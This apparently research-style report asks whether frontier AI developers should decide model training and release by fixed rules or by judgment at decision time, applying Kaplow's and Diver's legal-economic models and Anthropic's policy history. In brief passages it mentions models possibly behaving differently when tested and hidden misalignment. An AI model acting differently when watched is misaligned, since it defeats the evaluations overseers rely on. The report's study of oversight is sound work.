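# Rules or judgment in frontier AI decisions: how often they are made and when the evidence arrives

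## Frontier AI decisions, and what rules and standards are

Companies that build advanced AI models regularly have to use test results to decide whether to release a finished model. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, faced this decision in September 2026 with a model called Astra. It had already warned that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its classification. *Path to Astra* reports that, after further tests, OpenAI concluded that the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. The company's published safety policy ties the level to stronger safeguards, so OpenAI had settled part of the decision before the results came in. Someone still had to judge whether Astra had crossed the line and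 whether the safeguards were strong enough to go ahead.

Legal scholars call a requirement a *rule* if the people who write it settle its content before a case arises, and a *standard* if that work is left until a decision is due. Scholars in the economic analysis of law mostly agree that rare decisions and late-arriving evidence both favour standards. Frontier AI decisions seem to be rare, and the evidence for them seems to arrive late, but they also differ from the cases these scholars had in mind in ways that could matter a good deal.

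### Who decides what, and on what evidence

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the most advanced level. A frontier AI decision is a developer's or regulator's decision to train, use internally, release, restrict or withdraw such a model. Release gets most of the attention, but it comes after the decisions to train the model and use it internally.

Training comes first, and a developer can stop a training run partway. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. Ideally this documentation would amount to a "safety case", a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI treats that as an aspiration for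 now.

Next the company's own staff start using the model, often for research, while outsiders still have no access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes different precautions for research, internal deployment and external deployment. It lists sealed-off computing environments for research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse at scale for public release. Alignment tests check, roughly, whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended. A developer can also decide to hold back a whole class of models. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had stopped general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace.

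The developer makes most of these decisions itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is unusually explicit about who makes them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the training or release plans that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models impose much of the risk anyway.

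Regulators could also make some of these decisions. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a proposal from the US advocacy group ARI, calls for a legal procedure to prohibit, restrict or pause a model's deployment in the most serious cases. Anthropic's chief executive also wants legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embed evaluators in the companies, and set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

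The evidence builds up as a model moves through these stages. Before training, a developer mostly has its experience with earlier models. After training it has test results on the model itself, then logs of the model's behaviour in internal use, and after release it can observe how the public uses the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) draws on several of these sources to argue that its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment: the record of earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of the training processes actually used, and an alignment assessment of the models. Some evidence now comes from outside organisations. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce began working inside the company in November 2026 to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its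 monitoring.

### Capability evaluations and safety frameworks

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. Those that affect release decisions mostly test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, helping someone make a biological weapon, or doing AI research without human help. Testers set the model tasks, try to bring out its best performance, and compare the result with a threshold for concern. One of Anthropic's early tests of autonomy used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A test that doesn't bring out a model's best performance makes the model look safer than it is. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as giving the model several tries and keeping the best one, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

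The results feed into a *threshold determination*, a finding on whether a model has reached a capability level that triggers a safeguard or a pause. OpenAI's finding about Astra was one. These determinations can be close. Anthropic (2026) found in February that Claude Opus 4.6 fell below a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its risk report the possibility that this is more common than it believes.

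A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic published the first one in September 2023 and 11 other companies have since adopted something similar. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them. The original design listed capability levels and the safeguards each would require. These frameworks are the obvious place to look for rules in frontier AI, though the company that wrote one can usually rewrite it. Anthropic's framework reached its ninth version in July 2026, after a comprehensive rewrite that February.

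### What makes something a rule

The definition comes from the legal economist Louis Kaplow. What separates rules from standards, for Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, is whether the law gets its content *ex ante* or *ex post*, before or after people act. A speed limit is the standard illustration of a rule. Somebody worked out how fast is too fast before any driver set off, and all a court has to establish is how fast the car was going. "Drive safely" leaves that work undone. The court has to establish what the driver did and also decide what safe driving required on that road, in that weather. ("Standard" in this sense has nothing to do with technical standards, like those for plugs or file formats.)

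It is easy to slide from this into a different contrast, between simple requirements and complicated ones. An example from the legal scholar Colin Diver helps to keep them apart. Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, a 1983 article, imagines an official who has to decide when commercial pilots should stop flying. The official has a rough aim: a pilot should retire once the expected cost of accidents from letting the pilot continue exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement. Diver gives three ways to write this down:

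- Nobody may fly a commercial airplane after their sixtieth birthday. (US aviation regulators had in fact imposed this in 1959.)
- Nobody may fly a commercial airplane if they pose an unreasonable risk of an accident.
- Nobody may fly a commercial airplane if they fall into one of a long set of categories, laid out in tables that combine age, experience, hours in the air, blood pressure, eyesight and so on.

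Diver compares them on three qualities. Transparency is whether the words have a clear and shared meaning, accessibility is how easily people can apply them to a real situation, and congruence is how well the results match the underlying aim. The age limit is as transparent as a requirement can be, but it grounds many pilots who should keep flying and may let some fly who shouldn't. "Unreasonable risk" seems to match the aim, but people will interpret it differently. The tables may sort pilots accurately, but they are hard to apply.

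Adding an exception to the rule doesn't remove the trade-off. If the official keeps the age limit but exempts robust people in their sixties, someone has to define "robust". The definition could be vague ("reasonably healthy"), precise but irrelevant (Diver's example is bench-pressing 150 pounds and running five miles in 40 minutes), or based on the tables again.

In Kaplow's terms, the age limit and the tables are both rules, one simple and one complex, because an official worked out their content before any pilot came up for review. "Unreasonable risk" is a standard. It is shorter than the tables, but applying it may take as many separate inquiries. Diver also points out that wording alone can mislead. If everyone in aviation understood "unreasonable risk" to mean "older than 60", the two would be equally transparent. They would also both be rules, because their content would be settled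 before the case.

Writing on AI policy often classifies requirements by how detailed they are. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), for example, contrasts high-level principles with specific rules. This distinction overlaps a lot in practice with one based on timing, because specific requirements tend to be ones that somebody worked out early. But the argument about rare decisions and late evidence depends on timing, so this report uses the definition based on timing.

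### Most requirements are mixtures

Anthropic's policy mixes rules and standards. Some requirements are plainly rule-like. The company must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and at least 200 employees must get the unredacted version. Other requirements attach a firm deadline to a loose trigger. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that a model in internal use could pose certain risks that "significantly exceed" those of the models it has already analysed in public. The 30-day deadline is a rule, but Anthropic must judge what counts as "significantly" when the case arises.

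The threshold for automated AI research is more precise than most. A model would cross it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Progress in AI at double the normal pace would also count, but only if it is "plausible" that automation is a substantial cause, so even the numerical test requires judgment. In its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone, Anthropic mostly asks developers for "a strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely. It explains that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. ARI's proposal also mixes rules and standards. ARI calls it a "rules-based approach", but one of the triggers for halting a deployment is "substantial risks to public safety", which is clearly a standard.

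Two kinds of rule that matter for AI fall between the speed limit and "drive safely". A *contingent rule* sets in advance what the company will do for each possible test result. OpenAI's link between the Critical level and stronger safeguards has this form, though the more judgment it takes to find that a model has reached that level, the less the link works as a rule. A *presumptive rule* applies unless there is sufficient reason to depart from it. In a case Diver mentions, a US court ordered the Federal Communications Commission, the broadcasting regulator, to consider requests for waivers from its rules on "clear channel" radio frequencies. The rules stayed in force, but a station could now argue that its case was different.

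### When the judgment happens, and who makes it

In the legal model, a court decides what "safely" meant after the driver has driven. Kaplow emphasizes that people acting under a standard have to guess what a court will later say, and if guessing is harder than looking up a rule, their conduct will follow the law less closely. An AI company that judges its own model against a standard decides what the standard requires before it acts, so it doesn't have to guess. It is also judging its own conduct, whereas the court has no stake in the driver's conduct.

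The second difference is the more unusual. Officials apply many legal standards before the act. One of Diver's main examples is the Comptroller of the Currency, the US official who decides whether a new national bank may open, and whom congressional staff criticised for relying on vague standards. The judgment comes before the bank does any business, as it would with an AI release, but the Comptroller makes it rather than the bank.

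"Ex ante" and "ex post" get confusing at this point, because there is more than one event for them to refer to. It helps to lay out four moments in order:

1. Someone writes the criterion.
2. The evidence on the model arrives.
3. The company acts, for instance by releasing the model.
4. Harm appears, if it is going to.

*Decision-time judgment* means applying a standard between the second moment and the third, after the evidence arrives but before the act and the harm. Kaplow's courts apply standards after the act. The table shows where the main options fall, with invented examples.

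| Approach | When its content is settled | What the people settling it can know | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Moment 1 | Earlier models and general theory | No release until 90 days after training ends |
| Contingent rule | Moment 1, with the evidence at moment 2 selecting the response | The same, plus a guess at which results are possible | If the model passes this hacking test, only vetted customers get access |
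| Decision-time judgment | Between moments 2 and 3 | The test results on this model | Release only with a strong argument that the model is safe |
| Liability | After moment 4 | The results, the act and the harm | A court decides whether the company took reasonable care |

A presumptive rule starts in the first row, but someone may move it to the third if the evidence justifies it. Liability also affects decisions made before a court rules, since a company that fears a lawsuit will try to predict at moment 3 what a court would say after moment 4. The judge in the third row need not be the developer, because a regulator with the power to approve releases would also be exercising decision-time judgment.

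Actual decisions are less orderly than this sequence. Each decision about a model has its own four moments, so evidence from internal use arrives too late for the decision to allow that use but in time for the decision to release the model. Harm can come early if a model does damage during training. If a company rewrites a threshold after seeing the results but before acting, it has used a standard for that decision, even if its document originally stated a rule.

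The usual conclusion is that a frontier developer should adopt a standard and apply it with the results in hand. Working out a rule takes effort up front that pays off over many uses, but a frontier developer makes few decisions of this kind. Much of what it most needs to know about a model also turns up at moment 2, after the rule has been written. One objection is that the people applying the standard work for the company that stands to gain from release, and a loose criterion makes it easier for that interest to affect the result. Another is that if a release could lead to an irreversible catastrophe, there may be no later case in which to correct the mistake and no court that could make up for it. A limit fixed in advance might then be worth having even if it often turns out too strict.

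## Why rare decisions favour standards

The case for using standards in rare decisions is that they postpone the expense of working out what is allowed until a case comes up. Suppose a government wants to keep dangerous chemicals out of the water supply. It can study the chemicals and publish a list of banned ones, which is expensive but only has to be done once. Or it can forbid "hazardous" releases and let a court decide in each case whether the chemical was hazardous. The list soon saves more than it cost if cases come up every week, but it probably never does if one comes up every ten years.

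The chemicals example comes from Kaplow's encyclopedia entry *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), in which he credits earlier economists with several of the points. Among them, Ehrlich and Posner argued in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974) that a legislature should choose a rule or a standard according to which has the lower total cost. They expected rules mostly where people behave in similar ways, and they noted that specific rules need revising more often when circumstances change. Kaplow's 1992 article went further by separating the costs according to when they arise and who bears them.

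### Who pays, and when

Kaplow follows a law through three stages. First, a legislature or agency promulgates it. Second, people decide whether to seek legal advice, and then act. Third, an authority, such as a court, applies the law to what some of them did.

A rule takes more work to write than a standard. Whoever writes the list of chemicals has to study them in advance, including some that nobody will ever release, while writing a standard that just says "hazardous" takes almost no research.

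The standard costs more at the other two stages. A factory manager's lawyer can look up a chemical on a list, but under the standard the lawyer has to predict whether a court would find it hazardous. If a release ends up in court, the court also has to decide whether the substance was hazardous, which a list would have settled.

A rule can do more good than a standard with the same content, because people follow a law more closely when they can easily find out what it requires.

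### The model

An appendix to the 1992 article puts this into a small model. It has five quantities, three of which are differences between the two forms:

- *k* is the extra cost of writing a rule rather than a standard. The lawmaker pays it once.
- *n* is the number of people or firms whose conduct the law governs.
- *c* is the extra cost, per person, of getting legal advice under a standard.
- *p* is the chance that any one person's act causes harm. The authority steps in only after harm, so it can expect *np* cases.
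- *e* is the extra cost of deciding each of those cases under a standard.

For now, assume that a court's decision in one case gives no help in the next. The comparison then depends on who takes advice.

If nobody takes advice under either a rule or a standard, people act on their own guesses and do the same things under both. Only the costs of writing and enforcement differ, and the rule costs more overall only if *k* > *npe*.

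If everybody takes advice under either form, conduct is again the same, because people learn the same content from the rule and the standard. But each person pays *c* more to learn it under the standard, so the rule is more expensive only if *k* > *nc* + *npe*, which is harder to satisfy.

The third possibility is that people take advice under a rule but not under a standard, because advice about a standard costs too much. Now conduct does differ. People under the rule know what it requires and can choose their precautions accordingly, while people under the standard are guessing. The rule therefore gets credit for better conduct, minus what people spent on advice. Call this net gain *g* per person. If the accident rate stays the same, the rule is more expensive only if *k* > *ng* + *npe*. (If informed people cause fewer accidents, there are also fewer cases to decide, which helps the rule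 further.)

These people find advice worth buying at the rule's price but not at the standard's, which is higher by *c*. So, if they bear the full consequences of their choices, *g* must lie between zero and *c*, and the third case falls between the other two.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A government wants to regulate how 1,000 firms store a certain chemical. Each firm has a 2% chance of an accident, so the courts can expect 20 cases. Each case costs $10,000 more to decide under a standard. Advice costs a firm $200 under a rule and $700 under a standard, so *c* is $500. Writing the rule would cost $400,000 more than writing the standard. For the third case, suppose that knowing the law is worth $500 to each firm. Firms will then pay $200 to learn a rule but won't pay $700 to learn a standard, and *g* is $300.

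| Who takes advice | Extra cost of the standard after enactment, including lost gains | Cheaper form | Number of firms at which the two forms cost the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $200,000 | Standard, by $200,000 | 2,000 |
| Firms under a rule only | $500,000 | Rule, by $100,000 | 800 |
| Everybody | $700,000 | Rule, by $300,000 | About 570 |

Suppose that only ten firms store the chemical. Even if all of them take advice, the standard costs $7,000 more after enactment than a rule would, and the government would have to spend $400,000 to avoid that. This is the simplest form of the argument about rare decisions. The standard would still be cheaper if the numbers were off by a factor of ten, or even fifty.

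### Precedent

In many legal systems, a court's decision in one case helps decide the next. Once a court has held that a chemical is hazardous, lawyers can look up the decision much as they would consult a list of hazardous chemicals. The standard has become a rule, at least for that chemical, without the legislature incurring *k*.

This considerably weakens the effect of repetition. Suppose the 1,000 firms start storing the chemical one after another, and the first accident leads to a ruling that settles the matter for everyone. On average, about 50 firms will have started by then. If all of them took advice, they paid a total of $25,000 extra, and the one court case cost $10,000 extra. The standard's extra cost is then about $35,000 instead of $700,000, and it stays about the same whether there are 1,000 firms or 100,000. The rule's remaining advantage is that it guides firms that act before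 the first ruling.

That calculation is biased towards the standard because it assumes that a single $10,000 case provides as much guidance as a $400,000 study. A court mostly settles the situation in front of it, so if the 20 accidents all involve different storage methods, 20 courts may each have to start nearly from scratch. Precedent helps most when cases are similar, which is also when Ehrlich and Posner expected rules to do well.

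Precedent also needs cases. With ten firms, there is only about an 18% chance that any of them has an accident, so most likely no court ever rules. That saves the cost of settling the question but leaves it unanswered. The legal scholar Eric Posner's *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* describes how courts may derive a rule from earlier decisions that agree on a recurrent set of facts, and may fall back on a standard if the decisions are sparse or inconsistent.

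A standard can also become a rule without a court ruling. If everyone knows that courts will rely on a recent government study of dangerous substances, a ban on "hazardous" releases works almost like a list of banned substances. Kaplow treats this as essentially rule-like.

### High stakes, and the people who never reach a court

Kaplow's analysis does not support choosing a standard for important decisions because they need careful judgment, or a rule because nobody should improvise when a lot is at stake. Higher stakes make it worth spending more on research before writing the law, on advice before acting, and on getting the facts right afterwards, so *k*, *c* and *e* all go up in the model. If all three double, the number of firms at which the two forms cost the same doesn't change. High stakes would favour one form only if they raised some of these costs more than others.

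People also tend to underestimate *n* by counting only court cases. In the example, 1,000 firms have to decide how to store the chemical, but only 20 end up in court. If every firm takes advice, $500,000 of the standard's $700,000 extra cost comes from advice and $200,000 from the courts. A law that judges rarely apply may therefore still be well worth writing as a rule if people consult it often.

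Not everyone governed by a law needs to consult it, though. Kaplow gives the example of complicated rules about which roads trucks may use for hazardous cargo. Most drivers will ignore them, while the few who regularly carry such cargo will learn them, so the rules can be worthwhile even if hardly anyone knows them. High spending on compliance isn't necessarily a bad sign either, because it may mean that many people are in situations where the details matter.

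### Same content, fair enforcement

In the base model, rules and standards have the same content, so the list bans exactly the chemicals that courts would have found hazardous. This may seem to assume away the main complaint about rules, that they are crude, like the age limit for pilots.

Kaplow answers that people who make this complaint are comparing a simple rule with a standard applied with unlimited care. A fair comparison would give both the same amount of detail. Courts have limited time. In an ordinary negligence dispute over a modest sum, nobody commissions a series of expert studies, and the court may consider only a few of the factors that could matter. Tax codes are rules, yet they draw far finer distinctions than a jury would if asked how much tax a person should pay.

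This seems right, but it covers only rules that are crude because the lawmaker saved effort. Sometimes the lawmaker can't learn the relevant facts in advance because they don't exist yet. Then the rule and the standard will differ in content, and the formulas above leave out that difference.

The base model also assumes that enforcers are unbiased. The court may be slow and expensive, but it tries to reach the answer the lawmaker would have wanted. Lawmakers often write rules because they don't trust the people who will apply them, and *k*, *c* and *e* don't capture that motive.

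### Diver on licences and internal rules

Diver's 1983 article comes closer to the situation of an AI developer, though it is more about the precision of requirements than their timing. It groups the costs and benefits of a more precise rule under four headings: how well people comply, how often the rule gives the wrong result, what it costs to write, and what it costs to apply. Which heading matters most depends on the setting. An agency with many cases will want clear rules, because it bears the cost of applying them so often. Diver compared the penalty policies of four US agencies and found that the Mine Safety and Health Administration, which had the most cases, also had the clearest policy. Four agencies are a small sample, but the pattern fits the cost argument.

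Diver expects policymakers to favour "highly flexible or intricate" formulas when errors are especially serious. In this report's terms, a flexible formula is usually a standard and an intricate one is usually a complex rule, so this agrees with the point that high stakes alone don't determine which to use.

Officials tend to write vaguer criteria for granting licences than for prohibiting conduct, and Diver thinks they are mostly right to. A licensing decision is a prediction about future conduct, often on a large and complicated matter such as whether a new competitor should enter a market, and a simple test is likely to get it wrong. Such decisions are also relatively infrequent, but Diver doesn't think this settles the question of cost, because each applicant has a lot to lose and will presumably fight hard. The case for a loose criterion therefore rests mainly on its better fit, and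 less on rarity. There are huge numbers of driving licences, by contrast, and each matters little to society, so clear tests make sense for them even if they are sometimes wrong.

Diver also distinguishes requirements for the public from those for an agency's own staff. An agency selects, trains and supervises its staff, so it needs to spell out less for them. A safety framework is partly an internal document, which is a reason to expect its wording to be looser than a law's.

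Rules also have running costs, so *k* is not really a one-time cost. People who dislike an arbitrary line will keep asking for exceptions, and Diver points out that processing their requests can use many of the same resources as applying a standard.

### Rules that go out of date

The largest running cost may be revision. Fon and Parisi, in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, build a model that combines it with frequency of use. A lawmaker chooses how specific to make a law, *s*. The law applies *N* times. Each use has a value *V*, which increases with specificity and decreases with ω, the rate at which the law becomes obsolete. Drafting costs *F*, and each application costs *C*. Leaving out some further factors, the lawmaker wants to make this as large as possible:

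*N* · *V*(*s*, ω) − *F*(*s*) − *N* · *C*(*s*)

More specificity makes *F* larger and *C* smaller. The lawmaker should keep adding detail until the cost of drafting more equals the gain from it over all *N* uses. A higher *N* justifies more detail because the law is used more often, while a higher ω justifies less because each detail is worth less. If both rise together, as in a booming area of law, the answer depends on which effect is bigger. Fon and Parisi also find that laws which are hard to amend should contain less detail.

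Fon and Parisi check this against European civil codes, using the number of provisions as a measure of specificity. The French code of 1804 has 194 provisions on property and the German code of 1900 has 442, which they attribute to property law becoming more stable after feudalism ended. The French code has five provisions on accidents and injuries, against 62 in a draft European code from 2004. Here they think the industrial revolution had made older, more detailed rules useless. The pattern fits, but the number of provisions is a crude measure and the explanations came after the fact. In contract law the number fell, from 387 provisions in the French code to 273 in the German one, which needs a separate explanation based on France's established commercial tradition and Germany's need to unify diverse laws. Fon and Parisi call the evidence anecdotal.

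Revision also changes how to read Kaplow's formulas. If lawmakers have to redo most of the work every few years, they incur most of *k* again each time, so *n* should count only the people who use the law between revisions. That number can be small even for a law that lasts a century.

### Whether anyone can do the calculation

Eric Posner doubts that a legislature could use any of this. To choose between a rule and a standard, it would need to know the cost of writing the rule, the cost of enforcing the standard, the price of legal advice, the accident rate with and without advice, and so on. If it holds hearings and funds studies to get these numbers, it will learn enough to write the rule and might as well do so. If it guesses to save money, it has to decide whether guessing is good enough, which is another question about how much to spend on deciding, and the regress has no obvious end.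 In practice, he says, legislatures and courts generally imitate earlier laws instead of making these calculations.

This is a good objection to using the model for close cases, but it has less force when one of the quantities is extreme. In the ten-firm example, nobody needs an accurate figure for *k* to see that it is bigger than $7,000. A legislature can also often tell that a question would take years to study without doing the study, so it can sometimes know enough to choose between a rule and a standard without knowing enough to write the rule. In any case, the model is mainly useful for frontier AI because it shows which features of a decision matter, and several of those features look different in frontier AI.

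### What changes for frontier AI

The first difference is in *p*. In Kaplow's model an authority applies the law only after harm, so most conduct never gets judged. A frontier developer has to apply its criterion before every release, so the expected number of judgments is *n*, not *np*. If the ten firms in the example had needed a licence before storing the chemical, the standard would have cost an extra $100,000 to apply instead of $2,000. That is still well below the $400,000 cost of the rule, but the margin is smaller. The argument from rarity is therefore weaker for decisions judged in advance than for conduct that courts judge afterwards.

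The cost of advice, *c*, largely disappears for a company that applies its own standard. It returns when a regulator is the judge, and it could be large if a developer has to guess what evidence the regulator will accept for a model that took months to build. Customers, governments and rival developers may also plan around a company's criteria, and they have more to guess under a standard.

Kaplow notes that the analysis needs changing when a decision concerns future behaviour, as with licences. Deciding precisely is then worth more, because the outcome directly controls what happens next, and it matters less whether people have learned the details of the law. Both points apply to deciding whether to release a model, and they are reasons to examine it carefully first, which a developer could do under a detailed rule or a standard.

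The assumption that rules and standards reach the same content fails more seriously. No amount of research can reveal a model's test results before the model exists, and a contingent rule helps only if the developer has anticipated the relevant results. This reason to favour standards is separate from rarity and could hold even if developers made release decisions every day.

The formulas assume an unbiased enforcer, but a company that judges its own release has an interest in the outcome. This is a reason to favour rules, because a rule that is a waste of money according to the formulas might still be worth having as a check on that interest.

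Precedent works less well for frontier AI decisions than in the courts. A company can use its finding on one model as a guide to the next, and publishing its reasoning would help others predict later decisions. But nothing obliges the company to follow its earlier findings, and the next model may differ from the last in the respects that matter. Courts also build precedent largely from cases in which the harm has already happened, which is too dangerous a way to learn about the worst harms that AI could cause.

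The cost of writing rules is hard to estimate. Companies can lower it by copying, and those that wrote safety frameworks after Anthropic presumably didn't have to start from nothing. But revisions add to the cost, as Anthropic's repeated new versions suggest. If a threshold lasts only until the next rewrite, the relevant *n* is the number of decisions the company makes before then. A regulator's threshold would apply to every developer's decisions over the same period, so it could be worth writing even if no single company would find it worthwhile to write its own.

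## How often frontier AI decisions are made

The argument from rarity holds only if developers use a rule just a few times before it goes out of date. No developer makes close to a thousand release decisions a year. But developers make more of them than they used to, and each release involves several smaller decisions that come up at very different rates.

### The counts

When developers release a model, they usually publish a *system card*, a report on how they tested it and which safeguards they applied. Counting cards is a simple way to count releases. Here, one card counts as one release, even if it covers two models, and an addendum counts only if it introduces a new general-purpose model. Anthropic (2026) summarises its cards on its Transparency Hub. By this count, it made six releases in 2025 and 12 in 2026 up to 2 October, so its monthly rate more than doubled.

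OpenAI made seven frontier launch decisions in 2025: o3-mini, GPT-4.5, o3 together with o4-mini, gpt-oss, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Google DeepMind's biggest launches that year were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and it also released smaller and specialised Gemini models.

The totals depend heavily on the counting rule. Eight recent entries on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page include cards for an image generator, a voice model and a classifier that detects child abuse imagery. Only three of the eight concern the general-purpose GPT-6 models, and two of those are updates to existing models. The count is therefore eight if every entry is included, three if only the general-purpose models are, and one if updates are also excluded. But updates can require decisions of their own. OpenAI checked its August 2026 updates to GPT-5.6 against its threshold for AI self-improvement, found that neither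 reached the "High" level, and reused the safeguards from the original release.

Anthropic publishes enough to allow a rough count of the other decisions too.

| Decision at Anthropic | How often |
|---|---|
| Release | 6 in 2025, 12 in 2026 to 2 October |
| Threshold determination | Up to 40 between April and 2 October 2026 |
| Scheduled risk report | 2 to 4 a year |
| New kind of safeguard | At least 4 since May 2025 |
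| Exemption from a safeguard | One for each customer who asks |
| Start of a large training run | Not announced, probably a few a year |

The figure of 40 is ten system cards multiplied by the four thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Forty is an upper limit, because many of these decisions took little work.

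Anthropic introduced each of the four new kinds of safeguard with a particular model. It first applied a stricter package of security and misuse protections, called ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. For Opus 4.6, it added ways to detect and block misuse for hacking. It limited Mythos Preview to selected partners and gave Fable 5 filters that screen requests on several dangerous subjects. Most other releases reused existing safeguards.

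Exemptions are probably the most frequent decisions in the table. Some customers have legitimate work that the filters would block, such as biology research, and someone has to decide whether to trust them. In October 2024, Anthropic said it planned to judge such customers on their overall trustworthiness and how beneficial their use was. These cases resemble Diver's driving licences in that there may be many of them, they are fairly similar, and each matters less than a release.

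Any count of large training runs is mostly guesswork, since developers seldom announce when one starts. There are probably fewer runs than releases. Four of Anthropic's cards from April to June 2026 cover models with a knowledge cutoff of January 2026, meaning their training data is reliable up to about that month. These models may share some training work, but the common cutoff doesn't prove that they came from the same run, and models of different sizes need separate runs.

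### Which cases are alike

A rule saves effort only on cases similar enough for it to treat the same way, so none of these counts is quite the *n* in Kaplow's formulas. If a developer makes 12 releases and each raises a question nobody has seen before, they count as 12 different kinds of decision, each made once.

Mythos Preview is good evidence for the view that each model is new. Anthropic describes a bigger jump in capabilities than in its previous few releases, including the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The company kept the model from general release because of its hacking ability. It says its scaling policy did not require this, so it could not have made the decision by looking up a threshold in the policy.

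Tests also become outdated as models improve. A rule tied to Anthropic's 2025 tests of whether a model could automate AI research would have needed replacing within months. The tests were automated, and Anthropic could rule the danger out if a model scored below thresholds fixed in advance. Claude Opus 4.5 reached several of those thresholds in November 2025, and by February 2026 Opus 4.6 had maxed out most of the tests. Anthropic therefore also surveyed 16 of its researchers, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level colleague within three months. When it assessed Opus 5.5 in September, it cited a test built from engineering problems its staff had solved. The model scored 55.8%, whereas Anthropic would expect 85% from a model that could replace its research staff.

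The questions the tests are meant to answer have changed much less. In February 2025 Anthropic assessed whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help people plan a biological attack or could do an entry-level researcher's job. Its 2026 system cards still cover weapons and automated research, although the research threshold now refers to the whole research staff rather than one entry-level researcher.

Developers already treat many cases alike. Anthropic based its decisions on four of its 12 releases in 2026 largely on comparisons with a stronger model. For example, Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test of AI research, and Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, so Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5 hadn't either. For Haiku 5.5, the company skipped the weapons tests that need human experts and participants because the model was not at the frontier. OpenAI (2026) mostly applies the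 safety results for GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same underlying model given more computation per answer. These shortcuts come close to a rule that a model no more capable than one already assessed gets the same finding.

The rule doesn't always hold. On part of a test involving RNA sequences, Haiku 5.5 beat two models that were stronger overall. A weaker model can also be worse aligned, so Anthropic assesses alignment risk separately. OpenAI likewise tests GPT-5.5 Pro on its own where the extra computation could change the risk.

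Both views are partly right, about different parts of the decision. Developers constantly have to ask whether a model is weaker than one already assessed, and the answer is fairly clear. They have to decide what to do about an ability that no earlier model had once or twice a year, and those cases have little in common. Of the twelve releases in about nine months, Anthropic settled four mostly by comparison, and the other eight seem to have needed fuller judgment.

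### A dozen times, or once

Eight cases in nine months may already be enough to justify a rule. Kaplow writes that a type of act that arises "even a dozen times" may justify settling its treatment in advance. At that rate, Anthropic would reach a dozen in a little over a year. But a dozen is enough only if the rule is fairly easy to write and the cases are all of one type.

Some people would go further and say that one case is enough. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue in *Noise* (2021) that a one-off decision is best seen as a recurrent decision made only once. Their book is about unwanted variation in judgment, as when two judges give very different sentences for the same crime. This variation is visible only when decisions recur, but it is presumably present in one-off decisions too, since a different group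 of executives, or the same group in a different week, might have decided otherwise. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein conclude that methods which reduce variation in recurrent decisions should also help with one-off decisions.

This is a good argument for having a procedure. Before an unprecedented release, a company can decide that several people will assess the evidence independently before they discuss it, even without knowing what the evidence will be. It is a weaker argument for settling the content of the decision in advance. The company would still have to do all the work of writing a rule for a single use, because thinking of a decision as one of many doesn't create more cases to apply the rule to. Thinking of it that way also doesn't determine where a threshold should go.

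### How long a rule has to last

For decisions that do recur, the important number is how many come up while the rule is still good. The *rule lifetime* is the time from a rule's adoption until somebody has to replace it.

Suppose that a rule takes 60 more staff-weeks to write than a standard and saves 10 staff-weeks each time someone applies it. (These figures are invented.) It pays for itself after six uses. If eight comparable decisions come up each year, six uses take nine months, so the rule must stay valid for at least that long. In general:

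lifetime needed, in years = extra cost of writing ÷ (saving per use × comparable decisions per year)

The rule would have to last 18 months if there were four comparable decisions a year, and three years if there were two.

Anthropic's changelog dates every version of its policy, which makes it possible to check this against what has happened. The descriptions below come from that changelog, and "minor" is Anthropic's label, from its page of policy updates.

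| Version | In force from | Days until the next version | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | 392 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 167 | New thresholds; less specific tests and safeguards |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 44 | "Minor": a new weapons threshold; AI research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 286 | "Minor": more insiders left out of a security requirement |
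| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 37 | Comprehensive rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 27 | "Minor": AI research threshold clarified |
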